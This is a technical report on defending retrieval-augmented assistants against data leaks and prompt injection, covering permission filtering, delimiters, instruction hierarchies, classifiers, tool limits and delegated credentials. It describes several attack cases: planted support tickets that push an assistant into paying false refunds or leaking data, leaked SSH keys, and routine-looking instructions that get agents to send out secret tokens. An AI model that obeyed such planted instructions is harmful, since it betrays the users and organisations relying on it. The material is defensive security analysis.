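To apply the policy, the indexing program copies each document's access rules to all of its chunks. The rules may be a list of permitted users, but *HONEYBEE* (2025), a technical report on access control in vector databases, points out that such lists are hard to maintain with many users and frequent changes. Most organisations therefore assign permissions to roles, such as "support staff", and assign roles to people. When a user asks a question, the server identifies them from their login, looks up their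 roles and passes these to the search as a filter. Some databases offer row-level security, in which the database itself applies the rule to every row.

Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check on a system shared by three artificial tenants. A tenant is an organisation or department that uses the same system as others but should not see their data. Each tenant had 100 documents, and the researchers asked 300 questions about material belonging to other tenants. Without the check, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one unauthorised chunk, but with it, none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

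In the test, the check worked equally well whether the user's own software or the server requested it. But a user can modify their software to skip the check, so it has to run on the server.

Permissions also have to stay current. When an employee changes department or an owner restricts a document, the permissions stored with the document's chunks are out of date until the application updates them. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, trace leaks between tenants to the common practice of keeping vectors in one database and permissions in another. They put both in a single database, so that a search could never combine a new version of one with an old version of the other, and found no leaks between tenants in tests on 50,000 documents. This does not help if the official permissions are in another system, such as the file store that the documents came from. In that case,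 the application can check the permissions for the few retrieved chunks against that system just before giving them to the model.

Indexing errors will leave some chunks without a permission label. Liu and colleagues tested a system in which 12.5% of labels were missing and the search let unlabelled chunks through. The system had blocked unauthorised documents when the labels were complete, but with labels missing it copied protected passages in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Withholding unlabelled chunks is safer, and complaints from users who cannot find their documents will help reveal the errors.

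Asking a model to infer permissions is a poor substitute for labels. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter that judged access from users' roles and achieved an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter on the same task. A score of 1 would mean that a filter blocked everything it should and nothing else.

### Filtering before or after the search

An application can search the whole index and then discard chunks the user is not allowed to read, or it can search only the permitted chunks. Filtering after the search is easier to add to an existing system, but it can leave the user with no results.

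Suppose a user may read 5% of the chunks, and these are spread at random through the search results. Each result then has a 95% chance of being forbidden. The probability that all of the top ten are forbidden is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The user therefore gets no chunks about 60% of the time, and half a chunk on average. The search would have to fetch 200 chunks to return ten on average. These figures assume that permissions are random. In practice, results are often better because people mostly ask about their own department's work, but can be worse if other departments hold many similar documents that rank higher.

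In a test on synthetic data, Arceo and Narsing's search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then filtered them. Recall fell from 100% with 100 chunks to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. The filter leaked nothing at any size, but users would have had trouble noticing the problem, because an assistant with this fault reports only that it found no relevant document.

Restricting the search first avoids the problem. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a paper on assistants that keep long-term memories, describes a system that authorises every item before ranking any of them. This prevents forbidden items from displacing permitted ones, and it did so in all 10,000 histories that the researchers tested.

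A stronger form of separation gives each tenant or role its own index. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that if several roles share a document, each role's index needs its own copy of the vector, and a user with two roles may need another index for the combination. Searching a single index and filtering the results afterwards can be more efficient when users are allowed to read most of the collection. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that build the access policy into the vectors themselves, transforming them differently for each policy so that a query matches only documents under the same policy.

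| Method | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Works with any vector database | Too few results for users with narrow access, and the search handles forbidden chunks |
| Filter before or during the search | Full results from the permitted chunks | Needs a database that supports it, and every policy change must reach the chunks |
| Separate index per tenant or role | A search cannot reach another group's chunks | Duplicate storage, and awkward for documents that groups share |

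Researchers disagree about how dangerous late filtering is. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries, while Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing. Both results could be right if the 86.1% includes queries where forbidden chunks left the database but the filter then removed them. Those chunks may still end up in a log or a cache, and only one piece of code keeps them from the model. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend filtering during the search, filtering again afterwards, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a separate index.

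### Leaks around a correct filter

A search filter protects only documents retrieved through search, and it works only if it receives the user's identity. Many applications connect to the document store through one service account that can read everything. If the application passes on that account's identity instead of the user's, every chunk gets through the filter. An application that handles the user's identity correctly in interactive search can still drop it in a background job that summarises documents overnight.

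To save money, some applications store answers and reuse them when another user asks a similar question, without running the search again. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that such a cache can give one user an answer written for another. They recommend keeping a separate cache for each level of access, excluding personal data from cached answers, and deleting an answer whenever one of its source documents changes. Similarly, if an employee loses access to a document halfway through a long session, the document's text remains in the context unless the application checks permissions again at each turn.

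Summaries may lose the access restrictions on their sources. An application might combine a public product page, an engineering note and a confidential price plan into one overview, which it then indexes as a new document. The safest rule is to let a user read the overview only if they may read all three sources. The application must therefore record which documents went into each summary. Darapaneni and colleagues note that companies need the same kind of record to delete a person's data, because they must delete it from the chunks, vectors, summaries and cached answers as well as the original file.

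An attacker who obtains the vectors can train a program to reconstruct the passages they came from. In a study cited in Liu and colleagues' survey, the reconstructed text scored 83 for overlap with the original wording. A form of encryption that still allows similarity search reduced the score to 12. Deleting a document may not remove the risk, because some databases only mark a vector as deleted and keep it until they rebuild the index. In another study from the survey, researchers recovered text from such vectors.

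A low reconstruction score may reflect a weak attack rather than safe vectors. In a test on clinical notes, the attack recovered almost nothing even without a defence, because the reconstruction program could not handle medical language. An attacker with a better program might recover far more. Until there is stronger evidence, a company should restrict access to its vectors as tightly as access to the documents, and rebuild the index after deleting anything sensitive.

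### Extracting data through ordinary questions

Some applications let users ask about documents that they are not allowed to copy or read in full. For example, a publisher might sell answers drawn from its books. Permissions on whole documents help little here, because the model needs the text to answer.

Liu and colleagues built a test system with 192 documents to see what such users could extract. Without any defence, the models copied long passages from the protected documents in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases. The researchers then added a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source, and the copying stopped. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B, compared with 3.3% after a single question.

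The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 36.7% to 60.8%, but the increase is large. This increase suggests that a filter on wording does not protect the facts, and that a test with one question per attacker can make a weak defence look strong. Such tests are the norm, as only 11 of the 118 studies in the survey let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers.

Selective disclosure removes the sensitive parts of a document before the model answers from it. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a system in which the data owner writes rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant chunks and the rules that apply to them. One model call redacts the chunks without seeing the user's question, and another answers the question from the redacted text. A user who persuades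 the answering model to reveal its whole context therefore gets only the redacted version.

The researchers compared this with the simpler approach of putting the rules and the original text in the same context as the question. The privacy score in the table is the share of relevant rules that the answers complied with, and completeness is how much of the harmless information they kept.

| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, malicious question | Completeness, ordinary question |
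|---|---|---|---|
| Rules given to the answering model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Sensitive parts rephrased beforehand | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Sensitive parts masked beforehand | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Masking beforehand worked much better than relying on the answering model, particularly under attack. It still broke about one rule in five, so it would not be enough for medical records. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers used only two small models, 20 synthetic articles and one simple attack. They detected broken rules by searching for particular words, so an answer that revealed the same fact in other words could have counted as safe.

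A larger problem for the support assistant is that Al Masoud and colleagues assume nobody has planted anything in the knowledge base. The redacting model is not given the user's question, but it processes the chunks, and the researchers acknowledge that instructions in a chunk could switch the redaction off. Redaction with fixed patterns avoids this weakness but can only find data with a recognisable form.

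### Attacks through an entitled user

The same difficulty limits permission-aware retrieval. Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompt injections and found that permission checks stopped all of them from reaching another tenant's data. In those tests, the attacker was the user and submitted the injections with the question. However the question was worded, the database did not return documents that the user lacked permission to read.

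*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that even an attacker with few privileges can use indirect injection to make the model carry out unauthorised operations, by planting instructions in a document of low sensitivity. The permission check does not prevent this because it applies to the victim rather than the attacker, as in EchoLeak. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the assistant likewise leaked SSH keys belonging to its own user.

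Permissions still determine how much an attacker can take. An employee who can open 50,000 customer records exposes all of them to a planted ticket, so it helps to give each session less access than the employee has. The support assistant could limit each session to the records and tickets of the customer whose case is open. A malicious ticket would then expose little beyond the attacker's own records and any internal documents the session can search. Staff could no longer search other customers' tickets for similar faults in that session, but the company could provide that search in a separate session with no access to accounts, email or refunds.

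## Helping the model ignore instructions in retrieved text

A permission check does not stop a malicious ticket that a member of staff is allowed to read. Once a search returns the ticket, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the planted instructions. Developers can make that less likely by marking retrieved text as untrusted, by training the model to give that text less authority, or by scanning it with a classifier first. All three are model-reliant defences. The best current models resist the great majority of test attacks, but others resist very few, and studies from 2026 describe attacks that these defences often miss.

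### One stream of tokens

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection leads security teams to the wrong defences. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database determines what a command does before it reads the value.

A language model has no such step. It repeatedly estimates the next token from all the tokens so far:

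P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

The model conditions on the whole context, labels included, and processes all of it with the same computation. A model can learn to give less weight to text that follows a label such as "untrusted document", but this is only a tendency, and other text can outweigh it.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is using, but with a language model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and limit the damage.

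Complete separation would also defeat the purpose of RAG. A value in a database query never needs to change what the query does, but the application retrieves text so that it will change the answer. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) points out that useful outside content may contain instructions that an agent has to follow. For example, a manual's page on failed exports consists mostly of instructions. The model has to use those and ignore the ones in a malicious ticket, although both arrive as retrieved text.

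### Marking retrieved text

The simplest defence is to show the model where retrieved text begins and ends. Ordinary code puts delimiters around each chunk, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between them as information. If the delimiters never change, an attacker can imitate them, so the code should generate random ones for each request and remove any copies from the chunk.

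Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, can also alter the text itself, for instance by putting a special character between words, so that the whole passage is marked as untrusted. David C considers such marking worthwhile and notes that even simple XML tags around outside content can help.

If the indexing program recorded who wrote each document, the application can also tag each chunk with its source, such as "product manual" or "customer ticket". The developer's instructions can then state that only the manual determines refund policy, which gives the model a reason to reject a ticket's claim about refunds. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the user's request always specified which source should settle the disputed point. Two of the models cited that source in about 99% of the cases where they openly resisted an attack. The researchers did not run the same attacks without naming a source,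 so it is unclear how much naming one helped.

Marking fails when the model recognises the label but acts on the text anyway. Zhang and colleagues planted misleading content in 90 office, software and marketplace tasks and gave them to five models, most from 2025. Delimiters reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%. For one model, GLM-5, they seemed to backfire on attacks that misrepresented what a piece of data meant. It followed 18.6% of these attacks with delimiters and 7.1% without.

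Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better: attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time. Neither method reduced the share of harmless tasks that the models completed. These attacks were unusually hard to recognise, so marking may well do better against cruder ones.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Training can make a model more likely to respect the markings. Developers first decide how much authority each part of the context should have. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), reports that several vendors' documents rank the developer's instructions above the user's and give retrieved documents and tool results no authority.

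OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy. The training examples contain instructions of different ranks. The model learns to follow all of them if they are compatible, and to answer as if the lower-ranking one were absent if they conflict.

StruQ, an academic method, uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data. Ordinary code removes those tokens from incoming data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples where the data contains planted instructions and the correct response ignores them. SecAlign, a later method, uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the planted text. Meta has released a successor with open weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

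OpenAI has also automated the search for training examples. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models were already scoring near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests.

Such training can have side effects. After OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions, the model's score for handling conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its science and mathematics results barely changed, but a measure of how much people liked its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

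The ranking also puts all retrieved text at the same level, so it does not distinguish an official manual from a stranger's ticket. An application that needs this distinction still has to use source tags or separate indexes. More fundamentally, the model learns the hierarchy from examples and may not apply it to an attack unlike those examples.

### Results for current models

Most published results come from developers' own tests or from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, report OpenAI's figures. Anthropic published the comparison of Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the numbers. The last three rows come from a tracker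 that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cover the tracker.

| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, October 2026 | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
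| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two results differ widely, so figures from different tests should not be compared directly. One reason is that the tests allow different numbers of attempts. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. An attacker who can file fifteen tickets gets at least fifteen attempts, so the second figure is more relevant to the support assistant.

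Headline figures can also refer to direct injection, while users of a RAG application are exposed to indirect injection whenever the search returns text from outsiders. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Its results may not carry over to an assistant that searches support tickets.

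Safeguards outside the model can further reduce the success rate of attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without them. After Anthropic added a scan of incoming text and a check on risky actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios count as independent trials, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

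The two weakest models in the table have open weights. Companies sometimes choose such models to keep confidential documents on their own servers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that a company hosting such a model needs to know that the model is reasonably well aligned by default. The company would also have to supply any safeguards that a commercial service places around its model.

### Classifiers and false alarms

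An injection classifier scores how likely a chunk is to contain an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the application withholds the chunk or removes the suspicious part. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Some classifiers are small models trained on labelled examples, while others are general language models prompted with a description of what to look for. Damianakis and Psounis also list detectors that examine the main model's internal activity as it processes text.

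The application can scan chunks when it indexes them or when it retrieves them. Scanning during indexing happens once per chunk and does not delay answers. Scanning during retrieval delays every answer, but the classifier can also use the question to assess whether the text is relevant.

In EchoLeak, Microsoft's classifiers missed an email that resembled ordinary business correspondence. A list of forbidden phrases is even easier to evade. Such a list is deterministic, but it checks wording, which the attacker chooses. David C warns against relying on such lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

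Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a knowledge base has a million chunks, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks:

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier raises about 10,000 alarms to find 95 attacks, and misses five. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours. Automatically blocking every flagged chunk would avoid the review, but it would also remove almost 10,000 harmless chunks from search. Many of these would probably come from troubleshooting guides, because they are full of instructions.

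Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising the detection rate, because catching all 100 attacks would add only five real alarms. The application can also use source labels to scan only the text that outsiders wrote. The last row below shows the result if customers wrote a tenth of the chunks, including all the malicious ones.

| Chunks scanned | False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
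|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 100,000 from customers | 1% | 999 | 9% |

Attacks may be rarer than the example assumes. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A company that attackers target could face a much higher rate, which it would not know in advance.

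An application can respond to an alarm by limiting what the model can do instead of blocking the text. The support assistant, for example, could still answer from a flagged chunk but turn off email and refunds for that answer. A false alarm would then slightly inconvenience staff instead of hiding a useful document.

### Instructions that resemble routine requirements

Many tests use planted instructions that are obviously out of place. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested what happens when the same instruction looks like a normal part of the work. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token that its policy allowed it to send to only one trusted server. They ran each trial with a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token with the poisoned page but not with the clean one.

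Ten kinds of openly suspicious instruction all failed against GPT-4o, now an old model. When the researchers instead presented leaking the token as a routine technical requirement, GPT-4o did so in 40% of trials. This framing made five of the six models they tested much more vulnerable.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Five paraphrases of one successful attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, and the researchers calculate that an attacker who tried three would succeed about 96% of the time. However, when they wrote 13 new attacks from scratch, all 130 trials failed. It therefore seems hard to invent a working attack but easy to adapt one.

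The results suggest that GPT-4o did not recognise the request as a disclosure. Removing the confidentiality policy raised the attacks' success rate only from 32% to 38%, which is within the variation between runs. A broader policy that listed prohibited behaviours and banned sending the token "in any form" stopped the attacks in all 120 trials. When the researchers removed that general phrase but kept the list, the rate rose to 49%. Developers can improve a policy like this, but they can't easily tell whether the next version has a similar gap.

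SecAlign had the same difficulty. Rahman and Kim first tested a standard injection, which the undefended model followed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. Against the routine-looking attacks, the SecAlign model leaked the token in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. That difference is too small to show that SecAlign made leaks more likely, but there was no sign that it helped. This was a demanding test, because SecAlign's developers trained it to handle text rather than to protect secrets in an agent with tools.

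A separate classifier did much better. It was a smaller model whose only task was to decide whether a page asked for a secret to be disclosed or passed on, and it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones. Its prompt described the attack in advance, so the 100% detection rate is an upper limit. The broader policy also told the model what to look for, so it is hard to say how much the classifier gained from having a single task.

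The researchers also tried the attacks on the ChatGPT product, and all 48 valid trials failed. They could not determine which part of the product made the attacks fail, but the result shows that tests of a bare model can overstate the risk to a complete application, just as tests with obvious attacks can understate it.

### Attacks that tamper with the task

Planted content can also change the result of the user's task without replacing the task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user specifies that the platform's order record determines the refund. The buyer's evidence misstates the amount. If the agent believes this evidence, it still uses the refund tool to settle the dispute, but it pays too much.

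Zhang and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it contains an instruction. A buyer has the authority to say why they want a refund, but not to decide how much the platform owes them. A lie about those reasons is misinformation, not injection, and detecting it usually takes independent evidence.

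The researchers wrote 1,343 attacks that each relied on one kind of false premise, plus 90 that combined several. Some gave the agent a new goal. Others misrepresented what a value in the records meant or made a false claim about the current situation. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Defence | Success of all attacks | New goal | Misread data | False current state | Harmless tasks completed |
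|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| User's request repeated | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| Suspicious text detected and removed | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |

Detection and removal was the most effective of these defences, but its success depended heavily on the kind of attack. In tests with two of the models, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that gave the agent a new goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misrepresented data or the current state. Attacks of the second kind read like ordinary evidence, which makes them hard for a classifier to recognise. The defence also removed legitimate text in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the version of the defence and the model.

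Limiting which tools the agent could use did not solve the problem either. Under one such policy, 15.4% of attacks still succeeded, because they generally used tools that the task required. CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions, reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, but the agent completed only 13.3% of harmless tasks.

The success rates are for cases where an agent encounters planted content that fits its task. A real attacker has to guess the task, so the overall risk is lower. The support assistant is unusually exposed, though, because customers know staff will use it to handle refunds and can write their tickets accordingly.

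Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a source has authority over the decision its text would influence. A classifier could attempt this, but ordinary code can do it more reliably for important values. For example, the support assistant's refund tool could take the amount from the order record and ignore any figure the model supplies.

### Reasons to keep these defences

Most injections in circulation are fairly crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint searched the public web and found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results and attempts to steal data, but no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google did measure a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. People who set out to break a system mostly fail. Damianakis and Psounis found that only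 about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public competitions achieved their goal.

Stopping crude attacks is worthwhile because it takes little effort or money. Marking text takes a few lines of code, and choosing a resistant model may cost nothing extra. If 1,000 planted tickets reach a model that follows 3% of them, the later layers have to deal with 30 malicious tool requests, compared with 600 if the model follows 60%. This difference is especially important if one of those layers is an employee who approves emails and may stop reading them carefully after the first few dozen.

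Making a model more resistant to injected instructions can also make attackers easier to notice. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls so that security staff can spot the failures. A company that logs only successful actions would miss these failed attempts.

These benefits are smaller against a determined attacker, since success rates generally rise, sometimes steeply, when attackers adapt to the defence. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to put more effort into deterministic limits on what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable. A 3% failure rate might be acceptable when the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but would be far too high for an assistant that could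 email the whole customer database to a stranger.

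## Limiting which tools the application can use, and on whose authority

Once the model follows instructions planted in a ticket, the damage depends on what the application's tools can do. Developers choose which tools to connect, whose permissions each tool uses and which actions run without anyone's approval. OWASP attributes excessive agency to mistakes in these choices, which it calls excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 keeps all three causes, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Most of the remedies are deterministic, so they work however persuasive the ticket is. They are weaker when the attacker wants something the application is supposed to do, such as pay a refund.

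### Fewer and narrower tools

The easiest remedy for excessive functionality is to disconnect unneeded tools. OWASP gives the example of a tool that developers tried out and then replaced, but left available to the model. Disconnecting tools once is not enough, because suppliers change their products. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data. It recommends blocking such new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

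The remaining tools should be narrow. OWASP advises against open-ended ones, such as a tool that runs any shell command or fetches any web address. If an application needs to save its output, a tool that only writes files is enough, whereas a shell tool could also delete them. The retrieval tool that leaked documents from Atlassian's Rovo was open-ended.

In the support assistant, ordinary code could fill in the address of an email and the amount of a refund, leaving the model to write only the text. A planted ticket could not then change the address or the amount, because the model would not supply them. This would take extra development work, and the assistant could not handle requests its developers did not foresee.

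OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, because tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages can be used together to leak that data.

### One refund under two sets of credentials

The support assistant becomes a confused deputy, using its authority on an outsider's behalf, when the system receiving its request checks only whether the assistant itself has permission.

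Suppose trainees on the support desk may refund up to $100 per order, and supervisors may refund any amount. A trainee opens a case, and a planted ticket leads the model to request a $900 refund for the attacker.

In many applications, the refund tool logs in to the payment system through a shared service account that can refund any order. If a $900 refund is requested in a trainee's session, the payment system checks the service account's permissions and pays it, even though the trainee could not have issued it by hand. The payment system's log records only the service account, so an investigator cannot tell from it whose session produced the payment.

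With delegated credentials, when the trainee opens the case, the application obtains a token that identifies both the trainee and the assistant acting for them. OpenAI recommends exchanging such a token for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and one action. The refund tool might receive a credential that works only for this order and expires after ten minutes. The payment system then looks up the trainee's limit and refuses the $900 refund.

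The payment system has to make this check itself. OWASP calls this principle complete mediation, meaning that the downstream system checks every request against its policy and does not rely on a model to decide what is allowed. If only the assistant's own code enforced the $100 limit, a second tool or an overnight job could bypass it. Similarly, a tool that recommends products only needs to read the products table, so the database should deny it access to anything else.

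Giving the tool the trainee's full login would be simpler, but would give it too much access. In *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, Auth0, which sells identity software, describes a finance executive who wants an agent to check the day's meetings. With the executive's own token, the agent can also read all their email and open every document in their Drive. Auth0 suggests attaching permissions to the task, so that a task can post to only one Slack channel.

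Short-lived credentials also limit how long a thief can use them, but they complicate the response to an attack. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its credentials valid, and that revoking credentials does not stop work already under way. Security staff therefore need to be able to both stop tasks and revoke credentials.

Delegation does not stop a planted ticket that asks for an $80 refund, because the trainee is allowed to refund that amount. The payment system now checks the trainee's permissions instead of those of an all-powerful service account, but the model can still treat the customer's request as the trainee's. Document permissions have the same limit, since they do not stop a planted instruction from using documents the trainee is allowed to read.

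### Requests passed between agents

Some applications divide the work among several agents. The support assistant might pass refunds to a finance agent, which might use another agent to check for fraud. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* notes that at each step an agent typically passes on the original token, which gives the next agent more authority than its subtask needs, or passes no token, which leaves the work untraceable.

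DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* describes another shortcut, in which an agent obtains a new token in its own name. The payment system then receives only the finance agent's identity and applies that agent's broad permissions, as it would with a shared service account. DataRobot instead suggests a token that keeps the user as its subject and lists each agent in a nested record of who is acting, so the payment system could still apply the trainee's $100 limit after two handovers.

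Such a record shows who started the work, but not whether they wanted this refund. Auth0 warns that a finance agent may trust any request from inside the company, so an agent with few privileges can get it to carry out a transaction the user never intended. Such trust may also explain the high success rate in Chang and colleagues' multi-agent experiment. Each handover therefore needs its own limit on the task. The support assistant could pass on permission to refund one named order, but the finance agent could not extend that permission.

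OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency already listed a compromised peer agent as a possible trigger. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry explicitly cross-references OWASP's separate list for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). That list has categories for abuse of identity and privilege and for insecure communication between agents, so it is the better starting point for an application that delegates work.

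### Rules for individual tool calls

Credentials set the outer limit on what a tool can do. A tool policy can set a tighter limit for each task by checking the name and arguments of every call before it runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that blocks any call its current policy does not explicitly allow. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and updates it as the agent gathers more information, because a fixed policy would be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others.

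An attacker could try to fool this model too, so ordinary code checks each update. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

that is, when the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any new permission needs approval. A solver, a program that decides such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison.

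In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack. The policy model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack, and this expansion needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy model follows this instruction and proposes the email permission needed to do so, the solver flags the expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

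Other designs start from the organisation's existing rules. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs its checks in a gateway on a separate machine and ties them to the identity behind each request. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance to enforcement while an agent is running.

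Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents perform office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while reading planted instructions.

| System | Test | Attack success without the rules | Attack success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB, another agent benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| *NOMOS*, Gemma model | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% | 0.0% |
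| *NOMOS*, Llama model | AgentDojo banking | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| *NOMOS*, Gemma model | AgentDojo Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| *NOMOS*, Llama model | AgentDojo Slack | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| *aiAuthZ*, two 2026 models | AgentDojo banking, 20 trials each | 0% | 0% |

The 10.5% figure overstates the danger because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts a call or writes something in its answer. When *NOMOS* counted only harmful calls that ran, the figure for Slack fell to zero.

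The benchmark also missed some real harm. The banking tests reported an attack success rate of zero, but injections still diverted payments to payees the user already had. In the office tests with Llama, the agent carried out deletions ordered by the attacker in nine trials. The benchmark did count a travel attack in which the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy did not forbid this.

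*aiAuthZ* shows the opposite error. Its strict list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 100% to 80%. A payee list can therefore block genuine payments as well as let through false ones to approved payees. A better rule for refunds is to pay only the card that the customer used for the order, though this does not establish that the customer deserves the refund.

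The two models in the *aiAuthZ* tests resisted the attack without help, although the gateway still had seven attacker-directed calls to block. As models improve, such a test is less informative about the rules around them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore removes the model's resistance from the test. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call itself, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. The paper also compares its system with Progent under matched conditions. Progent came out 1.6 percentage points ahead, within the two-point margin set in advance for calling the systems equivalent.

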